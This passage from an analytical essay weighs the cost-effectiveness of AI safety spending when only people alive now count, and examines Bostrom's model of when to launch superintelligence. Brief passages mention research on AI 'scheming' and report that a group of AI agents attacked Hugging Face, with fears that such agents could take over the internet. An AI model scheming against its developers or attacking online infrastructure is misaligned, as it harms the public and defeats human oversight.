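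The defenders had good reasons to run the scenario, and the critics had good reasons to object to its label. AI safety could make the same mistake by treating a scenario in which AI takes over within three years as the central forecast. The scenario is a sensible stress test for a laboratory's security or a government's emergency plans. It becomes a problem if people who began by saying "suppose this happens" start to choose careers and reject slower projects as though they expected it to happen. The comparison is imperfect, because AI progress has not slowed the way coal growth did, and a fast scenario may turn out to be accurate. The label still matters, because planning for the most likely future often requires different things from preparing for the worst.

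### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

The debating and climate evidence gives reasons to expect trouble in AI safety, but does not show that it has occurred. Research on the AI safety community mostly describes how its members are connected and how they work, and has not measured whether their beliefs became less accurate after the public argument changed.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four settings in which people produce and pass on the AI safety community's ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these settings reinforce one another. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, choose a career after following debates on the forums, join an AI company, and then spend evenings reading safety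 papers on the same forums. Members also work in universities and policy organizations, which spreads their ideas well beyond the community.

Ahmed explained the project's origins in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 she saw Sam Bankman-Fried's money reaching a small, tightly knit community that was already well placed to influence others. Some grants freed computer science professors from a semester's teaching, and she thought recipients could take the money without looking into the ideas behind it. She had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. If there were many such people, Barnes's test would have been hard to pass under the old argument too, because people who stay for the community would not leave when a philosophical premise failed.

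The study describes the culture of AI safety but does not count the field's errors or compare it with another field. Most sciences also have their own meeting places, training schemes and prizes. Some of the practices Ahmed's team examined can also correct mistakes, since anyone can check a dated forecast when the date arrives. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and it gave one of the prizes to economists who argued from interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

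A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics found that researchers mostly work with others in their own field and that the links between the two fields are fragile. This makes it harder for criticism from one field to reach the other, but the analysis does not show which field needs that criticism more.

Outreach creates a more direct incentive to leave weak arguments unexamined. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth in 2022 and 2023 of university clubs, retreats and workshops on existential risk from AI. Many of the organizers were not experts in machine learning. They wanted people to contribute, so they had less reason to worry about whether the arguments were sound. Many advocates took up the plainer pitch in those years, but the incentive would exist with any successful message.

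Short timelines give researchers another reason to skip outside checks. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone expecting human-level AI within two years might feel: "We can’t be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Many researchers instead post their work on forums or preprint sites, where discussion is quick but readers often share their assumptions. The podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents this as a loop in which the community keeps reproducing the urgency that sustains it. The urgency could equally be justified. If human-level AI really is two years away, a slow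 review loses valuable time, and skipping it may be reasonable.

Transformer also reports a warning about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A group of researchers compared it with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when scientists who hoped for a particular result read too much into what the animals did. They feared that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI might also over-interpret a model's behaviour. They wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk seriously. Transformer acknowledges its own stake in the subject. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

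### Norms for checking claims

In July 2026, the engineer Navaie proposed eight principles for the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data unless doing so was dangerous, and report failures as well as successes. They would match the strength of each claim to the evidence, keep a running record of what they were unsure about, and label speculation. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim.

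Navaie also scored ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study:

| What the paper contained | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial test results | 4 |
| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| An independent check of the central claim | 0 |

The four papers with worst-case results were all about attacking models to find their weaknesses or making them robust. None of the six on training with human feedback or on models' inner workings had any. The most striking result is that none of the ten papers had an independent check, but with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28%. Navaie also scored every paper alone, and the measure is harsh on new work because other teams can usually replicate a result only after it is published. Without a matching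 sample from the rest of machine learning, the pilot cannot show that AI safety is unusually careless, and nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations openly.

The code is better suited to catching false claims of safety than false claims of danger. Navaie wants researchers to treat every claim that a system is safe as false until it survives serious attempts to refute it. That is a sensible rule for someone deciding whether to release a model. But the critics of scheming research were worried that researchers would overstate danger, and a community that demanded strong proof only of safety could let such claims through. Reviewers would catch them if they applied Navaie's principle about matching claims to evidence equally to claims of danger and claims of safety.

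The code covers only research papers, but its recommendation to give people the role of devil's advocate could also be useful for campaign speeches and introductory talks. In the debating experiments, Schwardmann and colleagues found that differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank during the debates, in which many people had to argue against their own politics. An AI safety group could ask its most persuasive speakers to sometimes make the best case that catastrophe is unlikely or far away. If the experiments are a guide, the speakers would come to find that case a little more believable, which would partly offset the effect of making the opposite case the rest of the time.

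## Is the work still worth its cost if only people alive now count?

Barnes worries about recruits who would not notice if longtermism failed, but this matters only if AI safety work needs the far future to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the American government suggests it does not. Lifland's 2022 calculation for donors is less reassuring.

### A government's sum

Shulman and Thornley, whose chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. An American alive today therefore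 has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then price a ten-year package of measures. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and sewage for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. The benefit takes five steps to work out:

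1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.
2. Each American's risk of dying falls by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may take ten years to arrive, so they discount it at 7% a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

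About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. If we leave out everyone born later, the benefit falls to about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which officials estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages paid in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley chose the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, whose main figure is $11.8 million. They also chose the higher of the two discount rates that the government's regulatory office tells agencies to use, and assumed that the government pays everything at the start and receives no benefit until the decade ends.

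The official inputs therefore all count against the package, but the most important input, the 0.1 points, is a judgement not derived from a model or data. Shulman and Thornley imagined a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and judged that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Their AI budget of "up to $10 billion" is also a rough guess, as is the assumption that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else.

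We use Ord's 17% only to judge whether the cut in risk is plausible, not in the five steps themselves. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it, and a cut of 0.5 points removes more than a quarter. Counting only Americans now alive, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.077 points, so the cautious version of the calculation leaves little room for error.

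### Toby Ord's reply

When Shulman and Thornley posted the chapter on an effective altruist forum, Ord was sympathetic but did not think concern for present people quite justified their conclusion. One problem was that the calculation works only for a large, rich country. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure. The benefit to Britain would then be 25 times smaller, and Ord said the package would fail a cost-benefit test there by about that factor. This overstates the shortfall, because the American benefit exceeds the cost by some margin. The package would still clearly fail in Britain, where the benefit would be about $26 billion (a twenty-fifth of $646 billion), or a fifteenth of the cost.

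Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a success. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cutting the harmful chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and more so once other countries joined.

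Ord also objected that a government should judge each part of a package separately. Suppose one half costs $200 billion and brings $500 billion in benefits, while the other half costs the same and brings $17 billion. The whole package would pass, but the government should fund only the first half. The spending in Thornley's package only just met the bar on average, so Ord expected much of it to fall below. Thornley conceded that a fuller analysis would need to deal with this, but thought each measure would probably pass on less cautious assumptions. The final chapter includes a calculation on less cautious assumptions. If the risk falls by 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

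That improvement depends heavily on the 0.5 points, and Ord had complained that officials usually frown on speculative estimates that drive large spending decisions. Thornley argued in defence that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is a fair point, but nobody has shown that the estimate is unbiased, and the people who made it already favoured the spending. To their credit, they based the main calculation on a figure a fifth of the one they believed.

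### AI on its own

Biological measures make up about 94% of the package's itemized cost, and AI about 3%. The biological measures can also be defended separately. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost. There has been no comparable AI disaster on which to base a similar case for AI research.

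The AI work is much cheaper, however. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of it would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, counting only the benefits to Americans now alive. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the work would need to remove about 1/500 of that risk. Ord's point about judging each part separately is therefore a bigger problem for the $122 billion pathogen network than for AI research. Combining them is also politically risky because, as another reader of the chapter noted, campaigners could win most of the package but lose the part that does the most good.

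Jones's *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) applies a similar test to AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagined a selfish public that gives no value to future generations. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. How much to spend then depends on what the money achieves. Jones's main case has three assumptions:

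- If nobody spends anything, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, and 8.3% even if the risk is only 0.5%. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost less than 0.2% of American GDP a year.

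Jones also worked out when the best amount is zero. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

T × ξ × W > 1

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives, ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. After allowing for age and discounting, a life is worth about 120 years of output per person, so W is 120 × 1% × ½ = 0.6. The product in the main case is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and a selfish public should spend nothing.

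Nobody has measured ξ. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied it from 0 to 0.99, along with several other inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that real spending would fail. In the January draft, Jones called spending at least 1% of GDP a year "optimal" in most scenarios, but in the published version wrote only that it "can be justified".

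Counting future people still raises the best amount to spend. When Jones added a future population only as large as the present one, the best share to spend in the main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the proportion of simulations with no spending fell from 33% to 15%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a planner maximizing social welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a chance of doom of about 1%. But the payments in that model continue forever, so it doesn't test the case where only people alive now count.

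### A donor's sum

Donors have a tougher standard to meet, because they can already save lives cheaply. Lifland used a cost of $4,500 per life for global health work such as handing out mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a list from an organization that evaluates charities, gives a more recent average of $5,500 for nets. Lifland compared this with other causes, counting only present lives:

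| Work | How Lifland got the figure | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Biological risk | The hopeful end of a range | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk to 5 billion people | $1,250 |
| Global health | An existing estimate for the best charities | $4,500 |

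The AI figure began with an estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and took the 1% as a share of the risk, so that a 10% risk would fall to 9.9%:

$100 million × 30 ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $3 billion ÷ 8 million lives = $375 per life

Lifland was unsure about both assumptions. If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost would be only $37.50. But Lifland suspected that the original estimate was too optimistic, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought that the projects available to fund were substantially less effective than it implied.

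For biological risk, Lifland started with a paper that put the cost of removing 1% of the risk at $250 billion, or about $104,000 per life. The paper called this conservative, so he guessed that the true cost was 10 to 100 times lower and used the lowest figure, which implies about $2.5 billion for each 1% of the risk. He said he was assuming the same effectiveness for nuclear war, but entered $25 billion. At $2.5 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost about $125 per life, the lowest cost in the table.

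Another problem makes the nuclear row look too good. The row combines the chance of any nuclear war with the death toll of a full-scale one. If we use Ord's 5% for a full-scale war and correct the price, the cost becomes $1,000 per life. The table is therefore a poor guide to whether a donor should prefer nuclear work to AI work.

The animal figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. One commenter, who gave chickens roughly the same moral weight as humans, thought that work against factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as preventing extinction. But someone who strictly counts only those alive now would have little reason to fund that work, because farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and reforms mainly help birds that have not yet hatched. This makes global health the more reliable comparison. AI safety looks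 12 times as cost-effective, but Lifland considered two causes "approximately" equal if they were within a factor of 10 to 100, because the estimates were so rough.

### Why the same work can pass one test and fail the other

The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Shulman and Thornley asked whether a government should pay for the work, while Lifland asked whether a donor has something better to fund. A government that follows standard cost-benefit analysis will pay $7 million or more to save one of its citizens, while a donor who cares equally about everyone can save a person for about $5,500. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* made the same point about Jones's $10 million per life, which is about 2,000 times what it costs to save someone through the best charities.

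Shulman and Thornley's package is a good buy for the American government but a poor one for a donor. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well under the government's limit. If we count lives everywhere, cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people, at $80,000 each. A donor could save about 15 people with mosquito nets for $80,000. Even with the preferred cut of 0.5 points and the unrounded budget, the package costs about $12,800 per life, more than twice as much as nets.

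AI research may reduce risk more per dollar than the package as a whole, but the estimates are far apart. Lifland estimates that $3 billion would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same cut that Shulman and Thornley's package achieves for $400 billion. Part of the gap exists because Shulman and Thornley deliberately used a low figure for a single decade, while Lifland's covers a century. Most of the money in their package also goes to pandemics. Still, the comparison shows how much Lifland's result depends on optimism about AI safety spending.

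Someone can consistently vote for government spending on AI safety and give their own money to malaria charities. The two tests become more alike as a government becomes more generous to foreigners. A forum writer extended Jones's model to countries that give foreign aid and found that even the small amount of altruism reflected in that aid roughly doubled the best level of AI safety spending. In the same model, a highly altruistic country would fund whatever saved lives most cheaply, as the donor does.

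A donor could also pay for advocacy, which few people have a selfish reason to take up. If $100 million of campaigning had a one-in-ten chance of persuading the government to fund Shulman and Thornley's package, it would save 500,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each. These numbers are invented, and they ignore whatever else the government might have done with $400 billion. The example still shows why a donor who prefers mosquito nets to alignment research might fund a campaign for government funding of that research.

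### How reliable is $375?

Lifland's figure of $375 per life is an average over $3 billion of spending, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would do. One commenter expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and thought extra donations would then achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. At that rate, AI safety would cost between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and only the lower end is cheaper than saving lives with mosquito nets. Another commenter had worked on estimates that assume each doubling of the total budget reduces risk by the same amount. In those estimates, AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than global health, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

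Lifland replied that AI safety researchers had not yet settled on their basic methods, so there might be no easy early gains to use up. He also doubted whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. If he was right, returns may not fall as quickly as the critics expected, but there is also less reason to trust the original estimate.

The AI calculation has another flaw if only people alive now count. It treats all eight billion of them as still alive, and no older, whenever the disaster comes. Suppose a typical person has 40 years left and the danger is equal in every year of the next century. That person would lose 40 years if the disaster came now, 20 if it came in 2046, and none if it came after 2066. The average loss over the century is 8 years, a fifth of the 40. Measured in years of life, this is equivalent to raising the cost per life from $375 to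 about $1,900. Jones's model already includes an adjustment for ageing, in which a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million today but $7.5 million in ten years.

Counting years of life rather than lives also favours the malaria charities, because they mostly save young children. If such a child has 60 years left to live and the average victim of a catastrophe has 32, AI safety loses almost half its advantage before any adjustment for ageing.

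Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) measured the benefit in years of life. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion years at stake. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and supposed that $1 billion could remove one-hundredth of a single year's risk. These figures give a cost of about $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis used ranges instead of single values, the average cost was $9,200 per year of life, or about $300,000 for one person's remaining years. He thought the work compared well with extra health spending in rich countries but was unlikely to be the best use of a donor's money.

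Lewis's cost per life is about 800 times Lifland's, mostly because of two guesses. Lewis guessed that the risk was 1% rather than Lifland's 10%, and that removing one-hundredth of it throughout a century would cost $100 billion rather than $3 billion. A commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* got $125 per life by assuming a 10% risk within 50 years and a cost of $1 billion. All three counted only present lives, so the value of future generations doesn't explain why their estimates differ.

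Lifland's original table also had a row for existential risk in general, at $125 to $1,250 per life. He based those figures on a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each cut of 0.01 percentage points in the risk. A critic pointed out that these amounts were what the fund would be willing to pay, and did not show that anyone could achieve such a cut for that price.

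The researcher behind the proposal replied that the work might still be that cheap, but admitted that much of the thinking had taken one afternoon, whereas the global health figures had taken years. Some of the researcher's favorite projects would also help survivors recover, so they would save few people now alive. The critic was right that the row is not evidence of cost-effectiveness, but Lifland's AI figure does not depend on it.

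### Higher risks and shorter timelines

Someone who shares Christiano's fear of a takeover within three years would not use a 10% risk spread over a century. The table below repeats Lifland's AI calculation with other inputs to show how the answer changes. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Risk from AI | $3 billion removes 1% of the risk | It removes 0.1% | It removes 0.01% |
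|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,750 per life | $37,500 | $375,000 |
| 10% | $375 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 30% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |

AI safety costs less than the $5,500 for mosquito nets in every row of the first column and in no row of the last. Raising the risk estimate from 10% to 30% makes the work three times as cost-effective, but Lewis's and Lifland's estimates of the cost of removing 1% of the risk differ by a factor of more than 30. Someone who puts the risk at 30% because they think alignment is very hard should also expect each dollar to remove a smaller share of it.

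Ageing matters much less if timelines are short. If all the danger falls within the next ten years, a person with 40 years left would lose 35 on average, so the $375 rises only to about $430. But shorter timelines also leave less time for the work to succeed. Lifland's $3 billion takes 30 years to spend, and at that rate a donor who expects the disaster in three years could spend only $300 million before it came.

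The same trade-off appears in Jones's model. The best policy is to spend 10.2% of GDP a year when the danger is 20 years away, 15.8% when it is ten years away, and 16.9% when it is five. The yearly share hardly changes between ten years and five, so total spending falls by nearly half, from about 158% of one year's GDP to 85%. A higher risk has a larger effect. When Jones let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average share rose from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the proportion of simulations with no spending fell from 33% to 13%.

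However, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, because it makes people more impatient. People who may not live to see the future care less about it, so they are less willing to spend money now to make it safer. Parents can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving something to their children, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit it.

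This seems to contradict Jones, in whose model a higher risk usually justifies more spending. The results may differ because Jones assumes a single moment of danger, after which the survivors live out their normal lives. If the danger continues every year, surviving this year is worth less. A donor who counts only present lives therefore has less to gain from getting through the first crisis if they expect AI to remain dangerous for decades than if they expect safety afterward.

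## Does leaving out the far future weaken the case for slowing AI?

Lifland, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley all asked how much safety work is worth, and such work need not delay AI. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing it down means some people will die waiting for it.

To a longtermist, the loss from delaying AI is tiny. On Bostrom's 2013 assumption that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a one-year delay uses up a billionth of humanity's time here, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in a billion. If only people alive now count, the loss is far greater. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. If a successful AI would have saved them all, a one-year delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 0.8 percentage points, almost eight million times the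 longtermist's threshold.

### Roulette or surgery?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long people alive now should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The question surprised some readers because his earlier papers had helped to found longtermism. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays in technology can be the best choice if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

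Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation, whereas critics of the AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery, but the disease will eventually kill them without it. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, since ageing will kill nearly all of us within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

The simplest version of the model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Launching gives people a longer life on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below

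1 − (remaining life without superintelligence ÷ remaining life with it)

Bostrom puts the average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

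### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But in this model 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2 points. The best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses about 1.25, and the best delay is more than nine years.

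The table gives Bostrom's results for the same rate of research as he adds further considerations, each row keeping those above it.

| What the model includes | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3% yearly discount on future life | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
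| Each extra year worth less than the last | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting strengthens the case for waiting because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. If life would be better after the launch, that is a reason to launch sooner. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Even in that row, for the three higher starting risks, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 18 to 21%.

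The speed of research matters as much as the starting risk. If the danger starts at 20% and research halves it every year, the best delay is about two years, and the risk at launch is about 4%. Very slow research also often favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest delays are best when the danger is very high and research makes slow but real progress. If the danger is 80% or more and research doesn't reduce it at all, never launching is the best choice in the models that discount the future.

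Bostrom expects research to go fastest once the finished system exists and people can study it. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years when the system is ready. If people could also speed up its development, they should follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" by skipping the five years and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

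These models overstate the harm of short pauses. They assume that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies less than 0.8%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At the real rate, the first year of waiting in the 20% example loses about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2, so the worthwhile delay grows from eight months to several years. The correction matters less for very long delays, since people's risk of death rises as they age.

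Some people need superintelligence sooner than others. The old and the sick cannot wait for a safer launch, and the very poor have less to lose from a failed one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favors an earlier launch. A later launch is favored if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, because a failed launch would then mostly harm the young. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year's life for excellent health.

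### A bargain most people would refuse

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of doom can also stand for the share of people one expects to die. One reader took this to mean that a 97% chance of killing everyone counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because after the certain killing the surviving 3%, about 240 million people, could rebuild, which is also the difference between Parfit's two wars.

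Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness, for example. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower risks, since launching at a 20% risk would count the same as killing a fifth of humanity.

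The objection succeeds against anyone who would decide by life expectancy alone. But people would die of disease during the wait, and someone who refuses the bargain still has to say how many of those deaths they would accept for a safer launch.

### Children and the future of humanity

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, so a calculation that leaves out these wishes is a poor guide even to the interests of people alive today.

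Bostrom had considered love of family and thought it made little difference overall, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. But this covers only relatives who already exist. He accepted that people also care about humanity's survival, but said it belonged in a separate analysis, which he had planned and set aside. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Still, someone can care less about future people and be horrified by the idea that there will be none.

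Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a considerably longer wait. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy is about 774 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be about 16%. They would still expect to live for nearly 700 years.

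In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A patient who needs heart surgery normally decides whether to have it, but a company that launches superintelligence would decide for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey showing what people would choose.

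### How likely is a life of 1,400 years?

The 97% threshold assumes that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill us, will certainly defeat ageing and that everyone will receive the treatment. If there is only a 1% chance of this and lifespans otherwise stay the same, the simple formula still gives a threshold of about 25%, because 1% of 1,400 years is 14 years, a large addition to 40 years.

Bostrom's calculation about future lives also multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous number. The argument still depends on an enormous number, now years of life for people who already exist, even though leaving out the far future was supposed to avoid such calculations. Someone who distrusts the first calculation should therefore be wary of the second.

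Discounting future years greatly reduces the problem. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If there is also only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence extends life this much, the threshold is about 7%. It would be higher for someone who expects life to improve greatly in other ways. The result depends heavily on how confident we are about the benefits, and people who want to build superintelligence soon tend to be more confident than most.

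Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom calculates the effect of death rates falling to the 1,400-year level as soon as the system was ready. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years, it becomes 6.3 years. He models the pace of safety research in great detail but does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Critics reasonably asked why he gave the obvious alternative to superintelligence so much less attention.

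Bostrom's general defence is that he is examining a single moral view, which he does not endorse all things considered, and that the paper does not by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not hold, and Bostrom states in his subtitle that the paper is about existing people. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice, and people will probably repeat it without the assumptions behind it.

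### Arguing for a halt in the name of the living

Other writers argue for stopping because of the danger to people alive now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their position is broadly compatible with Bostrom's model because they think doom is almost certain. At a 99% risk with no progress in research, never launching is best even in the simplest version of the model. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 36 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. They therefore disagree with Bostrom largely about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast research can make it safer.

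A campaigner with a more moderate estimate of the risk, such as Nanda's 10 to 20%, has a harder time arguing for a long delay, since people told that AI might kill them may also ask whether it might save them. At that level of risk, the best delay under Bostrom's basic timing model is at most eight months if research removes a tenth of the danger each year. The campaigner can reply that the model overstates the harm of short delays and the certainty of AI's benefits, but justifying a halt of several decades would require either a much higher risk or some concern for people not yet born.

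The two moral views may still support the same next step. One researcher in a forum debate about future people thought a delay of about ten years before the most powerful systems would make sense even on the present-lives view, but gave only about a 7% chance that society would come close to responding as strongly as that view requires. If AI is advancing much faster than would be best on either view, their disagreement about the ideal delay matters little in practice for now.

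Bostrom would still worry about how a delay came about. A government ban might exempt the military, drive research into secrecy or become permanent. Computers would also keep improving during a halt, so progress could be dangerously sudden once it resumed. He finds it safer for a leading company to pause by using up some of its lead, because that pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

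### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic has tried a small version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

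Amodei's reasons for slowing down concern the next few months and years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Longtermists would share these fears, but so could people who give no weight to future generations.

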